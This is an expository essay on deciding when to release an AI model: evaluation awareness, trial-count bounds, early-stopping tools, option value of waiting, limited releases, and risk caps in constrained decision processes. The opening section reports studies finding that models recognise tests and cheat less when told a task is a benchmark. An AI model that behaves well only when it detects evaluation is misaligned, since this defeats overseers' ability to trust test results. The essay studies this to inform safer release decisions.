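Language models can have a blind spot of this kind if they behave well only when they recognise a test. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest scored highest.

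Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Li and colleagues measured what models can tell when asked, so their results don't show whether models consider the matter unprompted and act on it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. A small experiment suggests that this influence may be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating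 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes contrary evidence from an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Models succeeded in 61% of runs in which they correctly guessed what the test measured, but in only 23% of runs in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

 

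A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested may also matter less than it seems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and co-authors that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave.

How much a pass lowers the chance of a flaw depends on the direction of the effect. Suppose a fraction *a* of flawed models recognise the test and pass as often as sound ones. At a loss of 10,000, testing once and releasing after a pass is worth 63.2 − 160*a*, which falls to zero when *a* is about 40%. If half of flawed models recognise the test, the chance of a flaw after a pass is 1.1%, and the developer should still hold. If all of them do, the chance after a pass is still 2%.

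Suppose that awareness makes sound models behave worse, so the test flags 40% of them instead of 10%. A pass is still good evidence, since a model that passes has only a 0.34% chance of a flaw. But the plan's value falls to 33.8 because the developer holds back many sound models.

More tests may not help, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A developer therefore cannot simply measure a and correct for it.

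### How much a clean run of trials shows

The release example assumes that a model either has a flaw or lacks it. Many tests instead estimate how often a model fails by running it repeatedly and counting failures. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

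If n trials produce no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 2,400 trials in total to show the same 0.2% limit.

The 95% means that a clean run this long would occur less than 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the bound. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the developer believed before testing. If all failure rates seemed equally likely then, the expected rate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.07% after 1,500. Folding back uses this expected rate, while the bound shows how high the true rate could plausibly be.

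The number of clean trials needed rises in proportion to the possible loss. If a single use of a model could gain 100 or lose 10,000, about 300 clean trials would bring the bound below the release threshold. If the possible loss were 10 million, it would take about 300,000. Passing the test in the release example is much stronger evidence than one clean trial, because that test catches 90% of flawed models, while a model that rarely fails will nearly always pass a single ordinary trial.

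Repeated use makes the requirement stricter. To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses below 0.99%, the failure rate must be below about one in 100 million, and showing this takes about 300 million trials without a failure. Some of the evidence may have to come from a limited release, which is itself risky.

### Stopping rules for language-model evaluations

Trials cost money, and evaluators often run the same number of them on every question, even after the answer is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program that the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2026 to end evaluations early. As results arrive, optstop computes a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true score with 97% probability given the data and the statistical model. It ends the trials when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. A fallback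 rule ends them if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with three levels of performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, with roughly 200 questions asked ten times each. With a chosen width of 5 percentage points, the program removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

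The rule has no term for the size of the loss, so it stops at the same point whether the loss from a failure is 200 or 10,000, unless the evaluator chooses a narrower width. Pilditch suggests narrower widths for high-stakes evaluations that need fine distinctions between models, but gives no formula linking the width to the stakes.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. This safeguard makes the program collect more data on rare events. In a simulation with an actual success rate of 0.65%, the program stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

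This is still too coarse for the release example. If trials are independent and all rates are equally likely at first, the interval would narrow to 1 percentage point after about 350 trials without a failure, but a bound of 0.2% requires 1,500. The program's group-level model for pass-or-fail scores also keeps each question's success rate above 0.25% for numerical stability, so it could not establish that bound with any amount of data.

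The safeguard applies only to low scores. If an evaluator counts safe behaviour as a success, scores will be near 100% and the safeguard will add no caution, so the evaluator has to count the harmful act as the success instead. Pilditch reasons that when a model can clearly do a task, "rare failures are less decision-relevant". That makes sense for measuring skill, but one of those rare failures may be unrecoverable.

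Pilditch also warns that repeated answers to the same question may be correlated, which makes the sample look larger than it is. If 200 questions are each asked ten times with no failures, the 3/n bound appears to be 0.15%. But if every repeat reproduces the first answer, there are only 200 independent trials and the bound is 1.5%.

When Wald's problem includes costs, the stopping point depends on the loss. In the release example, with the same test and error rates, the developer should run no tests if the loss is 200 and an average of about 2.5 if it is 10,000.

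## Waiting, and learning by limited release

Holding a model back yields 0 in the release example because the tree ends there. In practice, a developer who holds the model back can usually release it later, and may know more about it by then. Holding therefore has a continuation value on top of its immediate payoff, and a developer who releases now gives that value up.

Suppose the developer can wait a few months, by which time it will be clear whether the model has the hidden flaw, perhaps because researchers elsewhere are studying the same design. Waiting costs 10 in lost income, since staff and computers stand idle in the meantime. At the end, the developer releases a sound model and drops a flawed one, so waiting is worth

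0.98 × 100 − 10 = 88.

The loss from a flawed release does not appear in this sum, because a developer who waits never releases a flawed model. If the loss is 10,000, waiting is worth more than testing once (63.2), never releasing (0) or releasing at once (−102). If the loss is 200, releasing at once is worth 94, which is more than waiting is worth.

### Now, later or never

Economists first worked out the general argument for the case of land development. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, sets out the model that Arrow and Fisher published in 1974. Developing a tract of land is worth D₁ in the first period and D₂ in the second, and leaving it wild is worth P₁ and P₂. The owner knows all of these values except P₂, which will be higher than D₂ with probability h and lower otherwise. The owner learns P₂ before the second period, but cannot undo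 any development. The model multiplies second-period values by a discount factor a.

An owner who develops now gets D₁ + aD₂. An owner who waits gets P₁ now. Later, that owner develops the land if P₂ is low and keeps it wild if P₂ is high. Subtracting one expected value from the other shows that developing now is better only if

D₁ − P₁ > a × h × (P₂ − D₂),

where P₂ takes its high value.

An owner who expects to learn nothing, and for whom development looks better on average in the second period, should develop in the first period if D₁ exceeds P₁. If the owner expects to learn, D₁ must exceed P₁ by more than the amount on the right, which is the discounted expected loss in the one case where the owner would want the land back. The low value of P₂ does not appear in that amount because the owner would then develop the land anyway.

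In the release example, the left side is the 10 that the developer loses by waiting, and the right side is 0.02 times the loss L from a flawed release. Leaving the test aside, releasing at once is better than waiting only if L is below 500.

The now-or-never mistake is clearest when the loss is 2,000. Releasing at once is worth 98 − 40 = 58, so a developer who compares this only with never releasing would go ahead, even though waiting is worth 88. A positive expected value shows only that releasing now is better than never releasing. When the loss is 10,000, a developer who makes the same comparison would abandon a model that is very probably sound and forgo the 88 from waiting.

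In 1974, Claude Henry similarly concluded that the prospect of learning favours the choice that keeps options open, which he called the irreversibility effect. The proof is short for an all-or-nothing act that removes every later choice. Once the owner has acted, new information is worthless because there is nothing left to decide. If the owner waits instead, new information can't make the decision worse, because the owner can ignore it. The prospect of information can therefore strengthen the case for waiting but cannot weaken it.

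Graham-Tomasi extends the result to an owner who can develop part of the tract, when each further hectare adds less value than the one before and the benefits follow the same pattern in both periods. An owner who expects to learn develops no more land in the first period than an owner who does not. The amount chosen by the owner who does not expect to learn is the best one for the first period alone, and developing less early on never reduces what an owner can achieve later. An owner who expects to learn would therefore do better with that amount than with any larger one.

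Some economists treat the higher hurdle as a tax on early development, set so that an owner who ignores the chance to learn still makes the right choice. If the possible loss is 2,000, the tax on releasing immediately would be 40, four times the 10 the developer gains by not waiting.

### Two option values

Two measures of the value of waiting are in common use, and economists have sometimes confused them. One, quasi-option value, comes from work on the environment by Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Michael Hanemann. The other comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment, which treats a project that a firm can postpone much like a financial option. Fisher argued in 2000 that the two were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not.

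Traeger defines both in a two-period model:

Quasi-option value = (value of waiting with learning) − (value of waiting without learning)

Dixit-Pindyck option value = (the better of acting now and waiting with learning) − (the better of acting now and never acting)

The quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that one waits, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to wait.

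If the loss is 10,000, a developer who waits without learning will withhold the model, so waiting is worth −10. Waiting with learning is worth 88, so learning adds 98. If the loss is 200, a developer who waits without learning will release the model anyway, for a value of 94 − 10 = 84, so learning adds only 4.

| | Loss of 200 | Loss of 2,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 94 | 58 | −102 |
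| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then release if sound | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Quasi-option value | 4 | 40 | 98 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 0 | 30 | 88 |

The quasi-option value rises with the loss until the loss reaches 4,900, then stays at 98. Above 4,900, a developer who learned nothing more would hold the model, which already prevents the disaster. Learning is then valuable only because it lets the developer release a model that turns out to be sound, and the benefit of releasing a sound model doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

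A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. At a loss of 200, the quasi-option value is 4, but the developer should release at once. Traeger therefore adds a "simple option value", the gain from being able to act later even without learning. Waiting is better than acting now when the sum of the two values exceeds the net value of acting now instead of never. The Dixit-Pindyck value gives a simpler rule. If it is positive, one should wait, and if it is zero, the ordinary comparison between acting now and never acting gives the right answer.

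In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting it now has an expected net value of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the quasi-option value is 0.45 and the simple option value is 0.9. Their sum, 1.35, is more than 1, so the investor should wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 0.35. With a discount factor below two-thirds, the investor should start at once.

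The figure of 88 in the last row of the table depends on whether a developer who never releases the model also bears the cost of 10 for idle staff. The table assumes not, because a developer who drops the model at once can give the staff other work. In Traeger's definitions, a person who never acts has the same payoff in the first period as one who waits. Never releasing is then worth −10, and the Dixit-Pindyck value at a loss of 10,000 is 98. The other two entries in that row are the same either way.

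### When learning does not favour waiting

The short proof of the irreversibility effect covers only all-or-nothing acts. The effect can fail if a decision maker can choose how much to do. Larry Epstein published the standard condition for the effect in 1980, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains how that condition works.

Let x be the amount of the act in the first period, and let J be the best expected value available in the second, given x and the probabilities that the decision maker holds by then. Epstein's condition concerns the rate at which J changes as x increases. Better information never raises the best x if this rate is a concave function of the probabilities, and never lowers it if the rate is convex. This is because better information spreads the possible later probabilities further apart, which lowers the average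 rate in the concave case and raises it in the convex case.

The release example meets the condition for caution. Let x be the share of users who receive the model immediately, with no way to take it back. Giving it to one more user early makes no difference later if the developer would have released it to that user anyway, and does harm if the developer would have held it. The slope of J in x is therefore the lower of zero and the expected value of releasing. Since that expected value falls linearly as the probability of a flaw rises, the slope is concave in that probability.

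The best-known failure of the irreversibility effect concerns saving. A person spreads their wealth over three periods. Savings from the first period earn a known return, and savings from the second earn an uncertain one, but the person learns something about the uncertain return before the second period begins. Spending can't be undone, so the irreversibility effect predicts that people who expect to learn about the later return will save more in the first period.

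Epstein found that this depends on how willing people are to shift consumption from one period to another, which economists measure as the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. People with an elasticity above 1 save more, while those with an elasticity below 1 save less because information improves the later periods and they want some of that gain now. Narain and colleagues used simulations to separate unwillingness to shift consumption from risk aversion. The effect failed only when the elasticity was low, whether risk aversion was high or low. They consider this a special case because it rules out the usual practice of adding up discounted benefits over time, which the developer in the release example follows.

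It can also be hard to tell which choice keeps options open. A firm may have to buy machines before it knows the price of its product, and hire workers afterwards. Epstein found that the prospect of learning the price could make the firm buy either fewer machines or more, which he took as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues disagree because, if workers cannot easily replace machines, a firm with more machines can choose from a wider range of output, so the larger purchase is the flexible choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a simpler sufficient condition for the effect, that information is worth more to a decision maker with more flexibility.

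### When delay cannot be undone

Sometimes acting, rather than waiting, keeps options open. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) consider an authority that must decide whether to treat the sewage flowing into a lake. Trout may not return even after the water is clean, because another species has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if an authority that doesn't act in it could never gain by acting later, whatever it learned.

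The prospect of learning more then strengthens the case for acting at once instead of waiting. Information is worthless to an authority once it has let the critical period pass, but if it has built a treatment plant, it can stop treating the water should the lake turn out to matter less than expected.

The result requires the decision to be irreversible, in the sense that reversing it could never be worthwhile. If the authority cares little about trout, they may die out without making the period critical. The result also depends on when the damage becomes irreversible. If that happens only after a further period, some information arrives while the authority can still use it, whether or not it acted at first. Fisher and Hanemann show that the prospect of learning may then favour either choice.

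The release example assumed that waiting was safe. Suppose instead that, during the wait, there is a 0.5% chance that somebody steals the unreleased model and uses it to cause harm worth −10,000 that nobody can undo. A developer who gives up on the model can delete it, and a test takes too little time for theft to be a serious risk. Waiting is then worth

0.995 × 98 − 0.005 × 10,000 − 10,

or about 38, down from 88. That is well below the 63.2 for testing once and releasing after a pass, which also carries a risk of the unrecoverable outcome, but only 0.2%. Waiting becomes worse than testing once the chance of theft exceeds about 0.25%.

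The developer can do slightly better than either option alone by testing first, releasing after a pass and waiting only after a flag. This plan is worth about 66, because the developer then risks theft in only 11.6% of cases. An analyst who drew waiting and testing as alternatives would miss it.

### Information that comes only from acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the owner does. But some flaws in a model may show up only when many people use it. The developer can't find those flaws by waiting and has to let some people use the model.

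According to *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010), Miller and Lad, and separately Freeman, concluded in 1984 that if a landowner can learn about the effects of development only by developing, it is best to develop at least a small part now. The conclusion depends heavily on Freeman's assumption that any amount of development, however small, would reveal everything.

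Suppose the developer first releases the model to 1% of users, with gains and losses in proportion, and the delay to everyone else costs 9.9. A flawed model then costs 100 in the trial instead of 10,000. If the trial always reveals a flaw, this plan is worth

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 − 9.9 = 86.1,

almost as much as waiting was when time alone revealed the flaw.

If the trial reveals a flaw only with probability d, and the developer releases the model to everyone when nothing goes wrong, the value is 86.1 − 198(1 − d). The trial has to catch about 88% of flaws to be better than the laboratory test, and about 57% to be better than holding. The trial is also much less useful if the harm does not shrink with the number of users. If one flawed copy in the wrong hands is enough to cause the full loss of 10,000, the trial is worth about −112 even if it always reveals the flaw. That is worse than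 releasing to everyone at once, because the developer runs the same risk and also loses value from the delay.

Attanasi and Montesano drop Freeman's assumption and assume instead that the chance of learning grows with the amount developed. For example, felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, and deeper drilling is more likely to show whether there is oil. They define the waiting value as the gain from information that may arrive with time, compared with having to decide everything at the start. The testing value is the further gain when a test, meaning the development of part of the land, can also produce information.

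The chance to learn from a trial leads to more destruction when preserving the land is cheap, because an owner who would otherwise have waited now damages part of it to learn sooner. When preserving the land is expensive, the chance to run a trial often reduces destruction, because an owner who would otherwise have developed everything at once now develops only part of the land and may keep the rest. Attanasi and Montesano also found that a trial is worth more when waiting is more likely to bring information too, so the two sources of information partly complement each other.

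### Gans on the pace of AI adoption

A planner deciding how quickly a society should adopt AI faces the same question on a larger scale. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) shows that the answer depends on where the information comes from. He is responding to Acemoglu and Lensman, who recommended delay because they assumed that information about harms arrives with time.

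In Gans's model, the planner chooses a level of adoption between 0 and 1 in each of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b per unit and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing this in the first period equals the level of adoption, so a planner who doesn't adopt AI learns nothing. One who adopts it widely and notices no harm can be fairly confident that it is safe. Gans compares this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", in which the chance of finding the harm does not depend on adoption.

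The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimistic planner would adopt AI even without learning anything more, and a pessimistic one would not.

| Source of information | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

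Learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if the planner can reverse it. Even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period may adopt it fully to learn from the result. Suppose that each period the benefit is 100 and the damage is 10,000, and the discount factor is 0.9. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 1%. If the planner can learn by adopting and then reverse course, the limit rises to about 1.9%. A very pessimistic planner still adopts nothing, and if adoption is irreversible, learning by doing does not make such a planner adopt faster.

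The release example shows the same pattern when adoption cannot be reversed. Suppose the developer first releases the model to a share x of users, and the chance that this reveals a flaw is also x. If nothing goes wrong, the developer releases it to everyone else. This plan is worth

98 − 10(1 − x) − 0.02L × (x + (1 − x)²).

The last bracket contains the share of users harmed in the trial and the expected share harmed later if the trial misses the flaw. The best first release at different losses is then as follows:

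| Loss from a flawed release | Best release if nothing can be learned | Best first release if it can reveal a flaw | Value with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Everyone | Everyone | 94 |
| 2,000 | Everyone | 62.5% of users | 63.6 |
| 5,500 | Nobody | 55% of users | 10.7 |
| 10,000 | Nobody | Nobody | 0 |

The prospect of learning makes the developer more cautious when the loss is 2,000 and bolder when it is 5,500. If the loss is above about 6,200, no first release is worthwhile. A 1% trial would not help in this version of the example, because it would reveal a flaw only 1% of the time.

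Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which he considers comparable to those of earlier information technology. For such harms, it makes sense to assume that reversing adoption limits the damage. But in his model, reversal only prevents damage in the second period. If the whole loss occurs in the first period and nobody can repair it, the planner learns about it too late, even if switching the system off is easy. So reversibility supports faster adoption only when reversal would limit the harm, which it can't do if the outcome is unrecoverable.

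Gans notes that laboratory studies may be the cheapest way to learn and already work well for drugs and building codes, and he does not claim that learning by doing is always better. Laboratory studies are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to AI, because they can show only AI's direct effects. For example, AI may discourage students by making assessment harder but also give them new ways to learn, and the overall effect may not appear until schools have adapted.

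### Asking someone who already knows

If waiting reveals nothing and one failed trial may prevent any more, the decision maker can still ask someone who knows which acts are safe. But Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a learning program that asks such a mentor less and less often will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

In their proof, Plaut and colleagues consider situations arranged along a line, divided into many short sections, with two possible actions. In each section one action is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and which is which varies independently from section to section. The mentor's answer about one section therefore doesn't help the program with the next. If the program asks less and less often, it has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, because the proof assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly safe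 in a similar one. But these risks accumulate. After 10,000 wrong guesses at a risk of 0.1% each, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is less than one in 20,000.

If the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, the algorithm can ask the mentor less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor. It checks with the mentor at random times and tracks which candidate policies have agreed with the mentor. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is considering. Mistakes are rare because the algorithm learns the policy, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each one does.

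How quickly the rate of asking falls depends on how many features the program needs to judge whether two situations are alike. With n features and T rounds, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the bound for a million rounds is about 10% of rounds with one feature and about 72% with ten. The guarantee of eventual independence may therefore be of little practical use for a system in a complicated world.

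This first result is only about avoiding catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend it to a program that must also earn rewards and whose actions can permanently change what it can do later. They illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and the program has no way to tell them apart. It cannot learn by trying because its first choice is permanent, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help or some other assumption.

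Some earlier work avoids this difficulty by comparing the program with the best it could have done from wherever it ended up. By that measure, a program that lands in Hell performs perfectly, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the program's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, which includes the full loss from an early irreversible mistake. They prove that, if the program can learn the mentor's policy and apply what it has learned to similar situations, its average shortfall per step approaches zero while it asks the mentor for help less and less often.

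Both guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor can be safe in it almost all the time. A self-driving car can learn from a human driver, who knows a lot about avoiding crashes. A developer with a new kind of model may have nobody to ask, because no one has released such a model before.

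## Limits on catastrophe risk and measures of the worst outcomes

A developer with nobody to ask may use a risk cap, which is an upper limit, such as 1%, on the probability that a plan ends in an unrecoverable outcome. The developer then doesn't have to put a value on the disaster. A cap is also milder than putting survival strictly first, because any risk within the cap is acceptable. But backward induction can give the wrong answer when a cap applies to the whole plan, even if every value is finite and the analyst knows every probability.

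### One cap, two branches

Suppose chance leads to situation A or situation B with equal probability. In each, the developer can choose a safe option that gains nothing or a risky option with a 2% chance of ruin. The risky option has an expected gain of 10 at A and 50 at B. The whole plan's chance of ruin must not exceed 1%. The expected gains already count ruin as zero gain, so ruin counts separately only towards this cap.

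| Plan | Expected gain | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option at both | 0 | 0 |
| Risk only at A | 5 | 1% |
| Risk only at B | 25 | 1% |
| Risk at both | 30 | 2% |

An analyst who folds back by expected gain takes the risky option at both nodes, because 10 and 50 are both more than 0. The resulting plan gains 30 but breaks the cap, and the analyst has already discarded the safe options that could have reduced the risk. If the analyst instead checks the cap at each decision node, they reject the risky option at both, because it carries a 2% risk at either node, and gain nothing. The best plan within the cap takes the risk only at B, for a gain of 25.

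The identity behind folding back, U′ − U = q × (S′ − S), still holds for both the expected gain and the probability of ruin. But a sub-plan with a higher expected gain may also carry more risk, and how much risk the limit allows on one branch depends on what the plan does on the others. Whether to take the risk at A therefore depends on what the plan does at B.

### Carrying pairs up the tree

One repair is to keep more than one option at each node. The analyst records each sub-plan's expected gain and chance of ruin, and discards a sub-plan only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. This leaves (0, 0%) and (10, 2%) at A, and (0, 0%) and (50, 2%) at B. Combining them at the chance node gives the four plans in the table. The analyst then discards the plan that takes the risk only at A, because taking it only at B has the same chance of ruin and a higher gain. The cap is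 applied at the end, to the three remaining plans.

This is safe because, by the identity, replacing a sub-plan with one that has more gain and no more risk cannot make the whole plan worse on either score. The list of surviving pairs also shows how the cap affects the expected gain. Raising the cap from 1% to 2% would add 5, and lowering it to any level below 1% would remove 25.

The drawback is that the list can be very long. If chance leads to one of 20 situations, each with one safe and one risky option, there are over a million plans, and in the worst case none of them beats another on both scores. An analyst can shorten the list by rounding each chance of ruin up to the next 0.01%, which leaves at most 101 risk levels within a cap of 1%. Rounding up keeps the chosen plan within the cap but may rule out a good plan that only just meets it.

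### Putting a price on risk

A shorter calculation subtracts a penalty of λ per unit of ruin probability from the value of each option. The risky option is then worth 10 − 0.02λ at A and 50 − 0.02λ at B, so it is worth taking at A if λ is below 500 and at B if λ is below 2,500. Any λ between 500 and 2,500 therefore gives the right plan, which is to take the risk only at B. Ordinary folding back finds this plan because each node again has a single value.

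The resulting plan has the highest gain of any plan with the same or less risk. A plan with a higher gain and no more risk would also have a higher gain after subtracting the penalty for risk, so folding back would have chosen it instead. The analyst has to find a penalty rate that keeps the plan's risk within the cap, usually by trying several.

The price plays the same role as the loss L in the release example. If the values exclude the harm itself, releasing at once is worth 98, with a 2% chance of releasing a flawed model. Testing and releasing only after a pass is worth 83.2, with a 0.2% chance, and holding is worth 0, with no chance. Testing is therefore the best choice under any cap from 0.2% up to just below 2%, as it is for any loss between 822 and 41,600. A developer who accepts a cap of 1% but refuses to put a figure on the disaster makes the same choice as one who puts the loss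 in that range.

However, the best plan under a cap on catastrophe risk is not always optimal under some fixed penalty on that risk. Suppose chance leads to B with probability 80% and to A with probability 20%. Taking the risk only at B now carries a total risk of 1.6%, which exceeds the cap. Taking it only at A carries a total risk of 0.4% and gains 2, and is the best plan within the cap. But any penalty low enough to justify the risk at A also justifies it at B, so no penalty makes that plan optimal.

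The developer can do better by randomizing. Taking the risk at B 62.5% of the time, and never at A, uses exactly the 1% that the cap allows and gains 25 on average. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small, similar example in which the best plan picks each of two actions half the time, so its expected cost is exactly the limit of 0.5. A safety filter that blocks any action that exceeds the limit on its own would block one of the two and so rule out this plan.

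Tossing a coin to choose between a safe option and a risky one never helps under expected utility, because the average of two options can't exceed the better one. It helps under a cap on catastrophe risk because the cap applies to the average risk across both results of the toss. If the coin lands on the risky side, the developer still faces the full 2% risk.

Engineers who train software agents often limit risk by penalizing it, using weights called Lagrange multipliers that they adjust during training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept that this method can balance reward and risk well after enough training and tuning. But it can't guarantee that the agent stays within its risk limit at any given moment, which matters if training takes place in the real world.

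### Tracking the remaining allowance

The third repair treats the permitted risk as something the developer can divide among the branches. Let W(n, x) be the highest expected gain from node n onwards if the chance of ruin from there must not exceed x. At a chance node,

W(n, x) = the maximum of p₁W(n₁, x₁) + p₂W(n₂, x₂) + …, over allowances with p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … ≤ x.

In the original tree, the developer starts with an allowance of 1% and gives 2% to B and nothing to A. This stays within the 1% cap because the plan reaches B only half the time. The 2% allowance permits the risky option at B, so the total is 0.5 × 50 = 25.

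Folding back works again because the allowance is part of the situation, so the same node with an allowance of 1% and with one of 2% counts as two points in the tree. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this idea for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent chooses both an action and how much expected cost to permit after it. Their proof that this loses nothing covers only environments without chance, and their limit on costs during training depends on how accurately the agent has learned to predict those costs.

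Several related methods track a resource that the agent uses up. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) both add the remaining budget to the state. If a robot starts with 10 units of battery and a move takes 3, it continues with 7. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves by backward induction that, under a given plan, the chance of overspending from any point depends only on the state, the remaining budget and the time. At the last step this chance is 1 if the budget is below zero and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step it is the average of the chances at the possible next steps, weighted by how likely each one is.

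Tracking an allowance makes the calculation larger. A developer who considers allowances from 0 to 2% in steps of 0.01% has 201 versions of every node, and a second cap on a different kind of disaster would raise this to 40,401. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* also notes that the computing effort depends on the size of the enlarged set of states.

### Haviv's counterexample

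The tree with A and B shows that a cap interferes with the search for a plan. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the best plan under a limit can also violate Bellman's principle of optimality. A process starts at a point x. Half the time it enters a set of states that pays nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a point y, where the decision maker chooses between two options:

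- Option a pays 10 per period and spends 5% of the time in bad states.
- Option b pays 20 per period and spends 10% of the time in bad states.

The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. Calculated from x, this share is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% with option a, which just meets the limit, and 15% with option b, which exceeds it. Calculated from y, the share with option b is 10%, so b meets the limit, and it has twice the reward of a. The best plan made at x therefore chooses a at y, but someone who started at y would choose b.

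Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the two decision makers are solving different problems. Going from x to y has already used up part of the limit. To keep the total within 12.5%, the share of time in bad states after y can be at most 5%, since 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. Under that tighter limit, option a is the only one allowed at y, and Bellman's principle holds again.

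If a different sub-plan at y met the adjusted limit and had a higher payoff, swapping it in would improve the whole plan without breaking the original limit, so the original plan would not have been the best. In the tree with A and B, the adjusted limit is 2% at B and zero at A, matching the allowances above. But an analyst can't compute the adjusted limit at one node without knowing how much risk the best plan takes everywhere else, so the adjustment explains why a finished plan is consistent but isn't enough to find that plan.

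Chong and colleagues also show that an adjusted limit can become absurdly loose. In one of their examples, a person has a tiny chance of winning a lottery and wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. After losing the lottery, the person will be broke 20% of the time without buying a yacht and 40% of the time after buying one, so the plan is not to buy it. If the chance of winning is 1%, the adjusted limit after a win is

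(30% − 0.99 × 20%) / 0.01 = 1,020%,

which is no limit at all. The winner may squander everything, because winning was so unlikely that ruin in that branch hardly affects the average.

The same thing can happen with a cap on the probability of catastrophe. If B had a probability of only 1% and the developer took no risk at A, a cap of 1% would permit certain ruin at B. In any branch less likely than the cap, as emergencies often are, a plan can allow any level of risk if the risk elsewhere is low enough.

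Some researchers object that a safety guarantee should not change with earlier outcomes. A related objection, which Chong and colleagues take from a 2009 paper by Alexander Shapiro, is that a decision should not depend on events that can no longer happen. At y, the decision maker knows that the process has avoided the worst set of states, yet those states are the only reason to reject option b.

How serious this is depends on whom the cap protects. A regulator who oversees many developers and wants to limit the total number of disasters can reasonably allow more risk where it brings the most benefit. But the people who live with the consequences at B face a 2% risk, which the developer's caution at A does not reduce.

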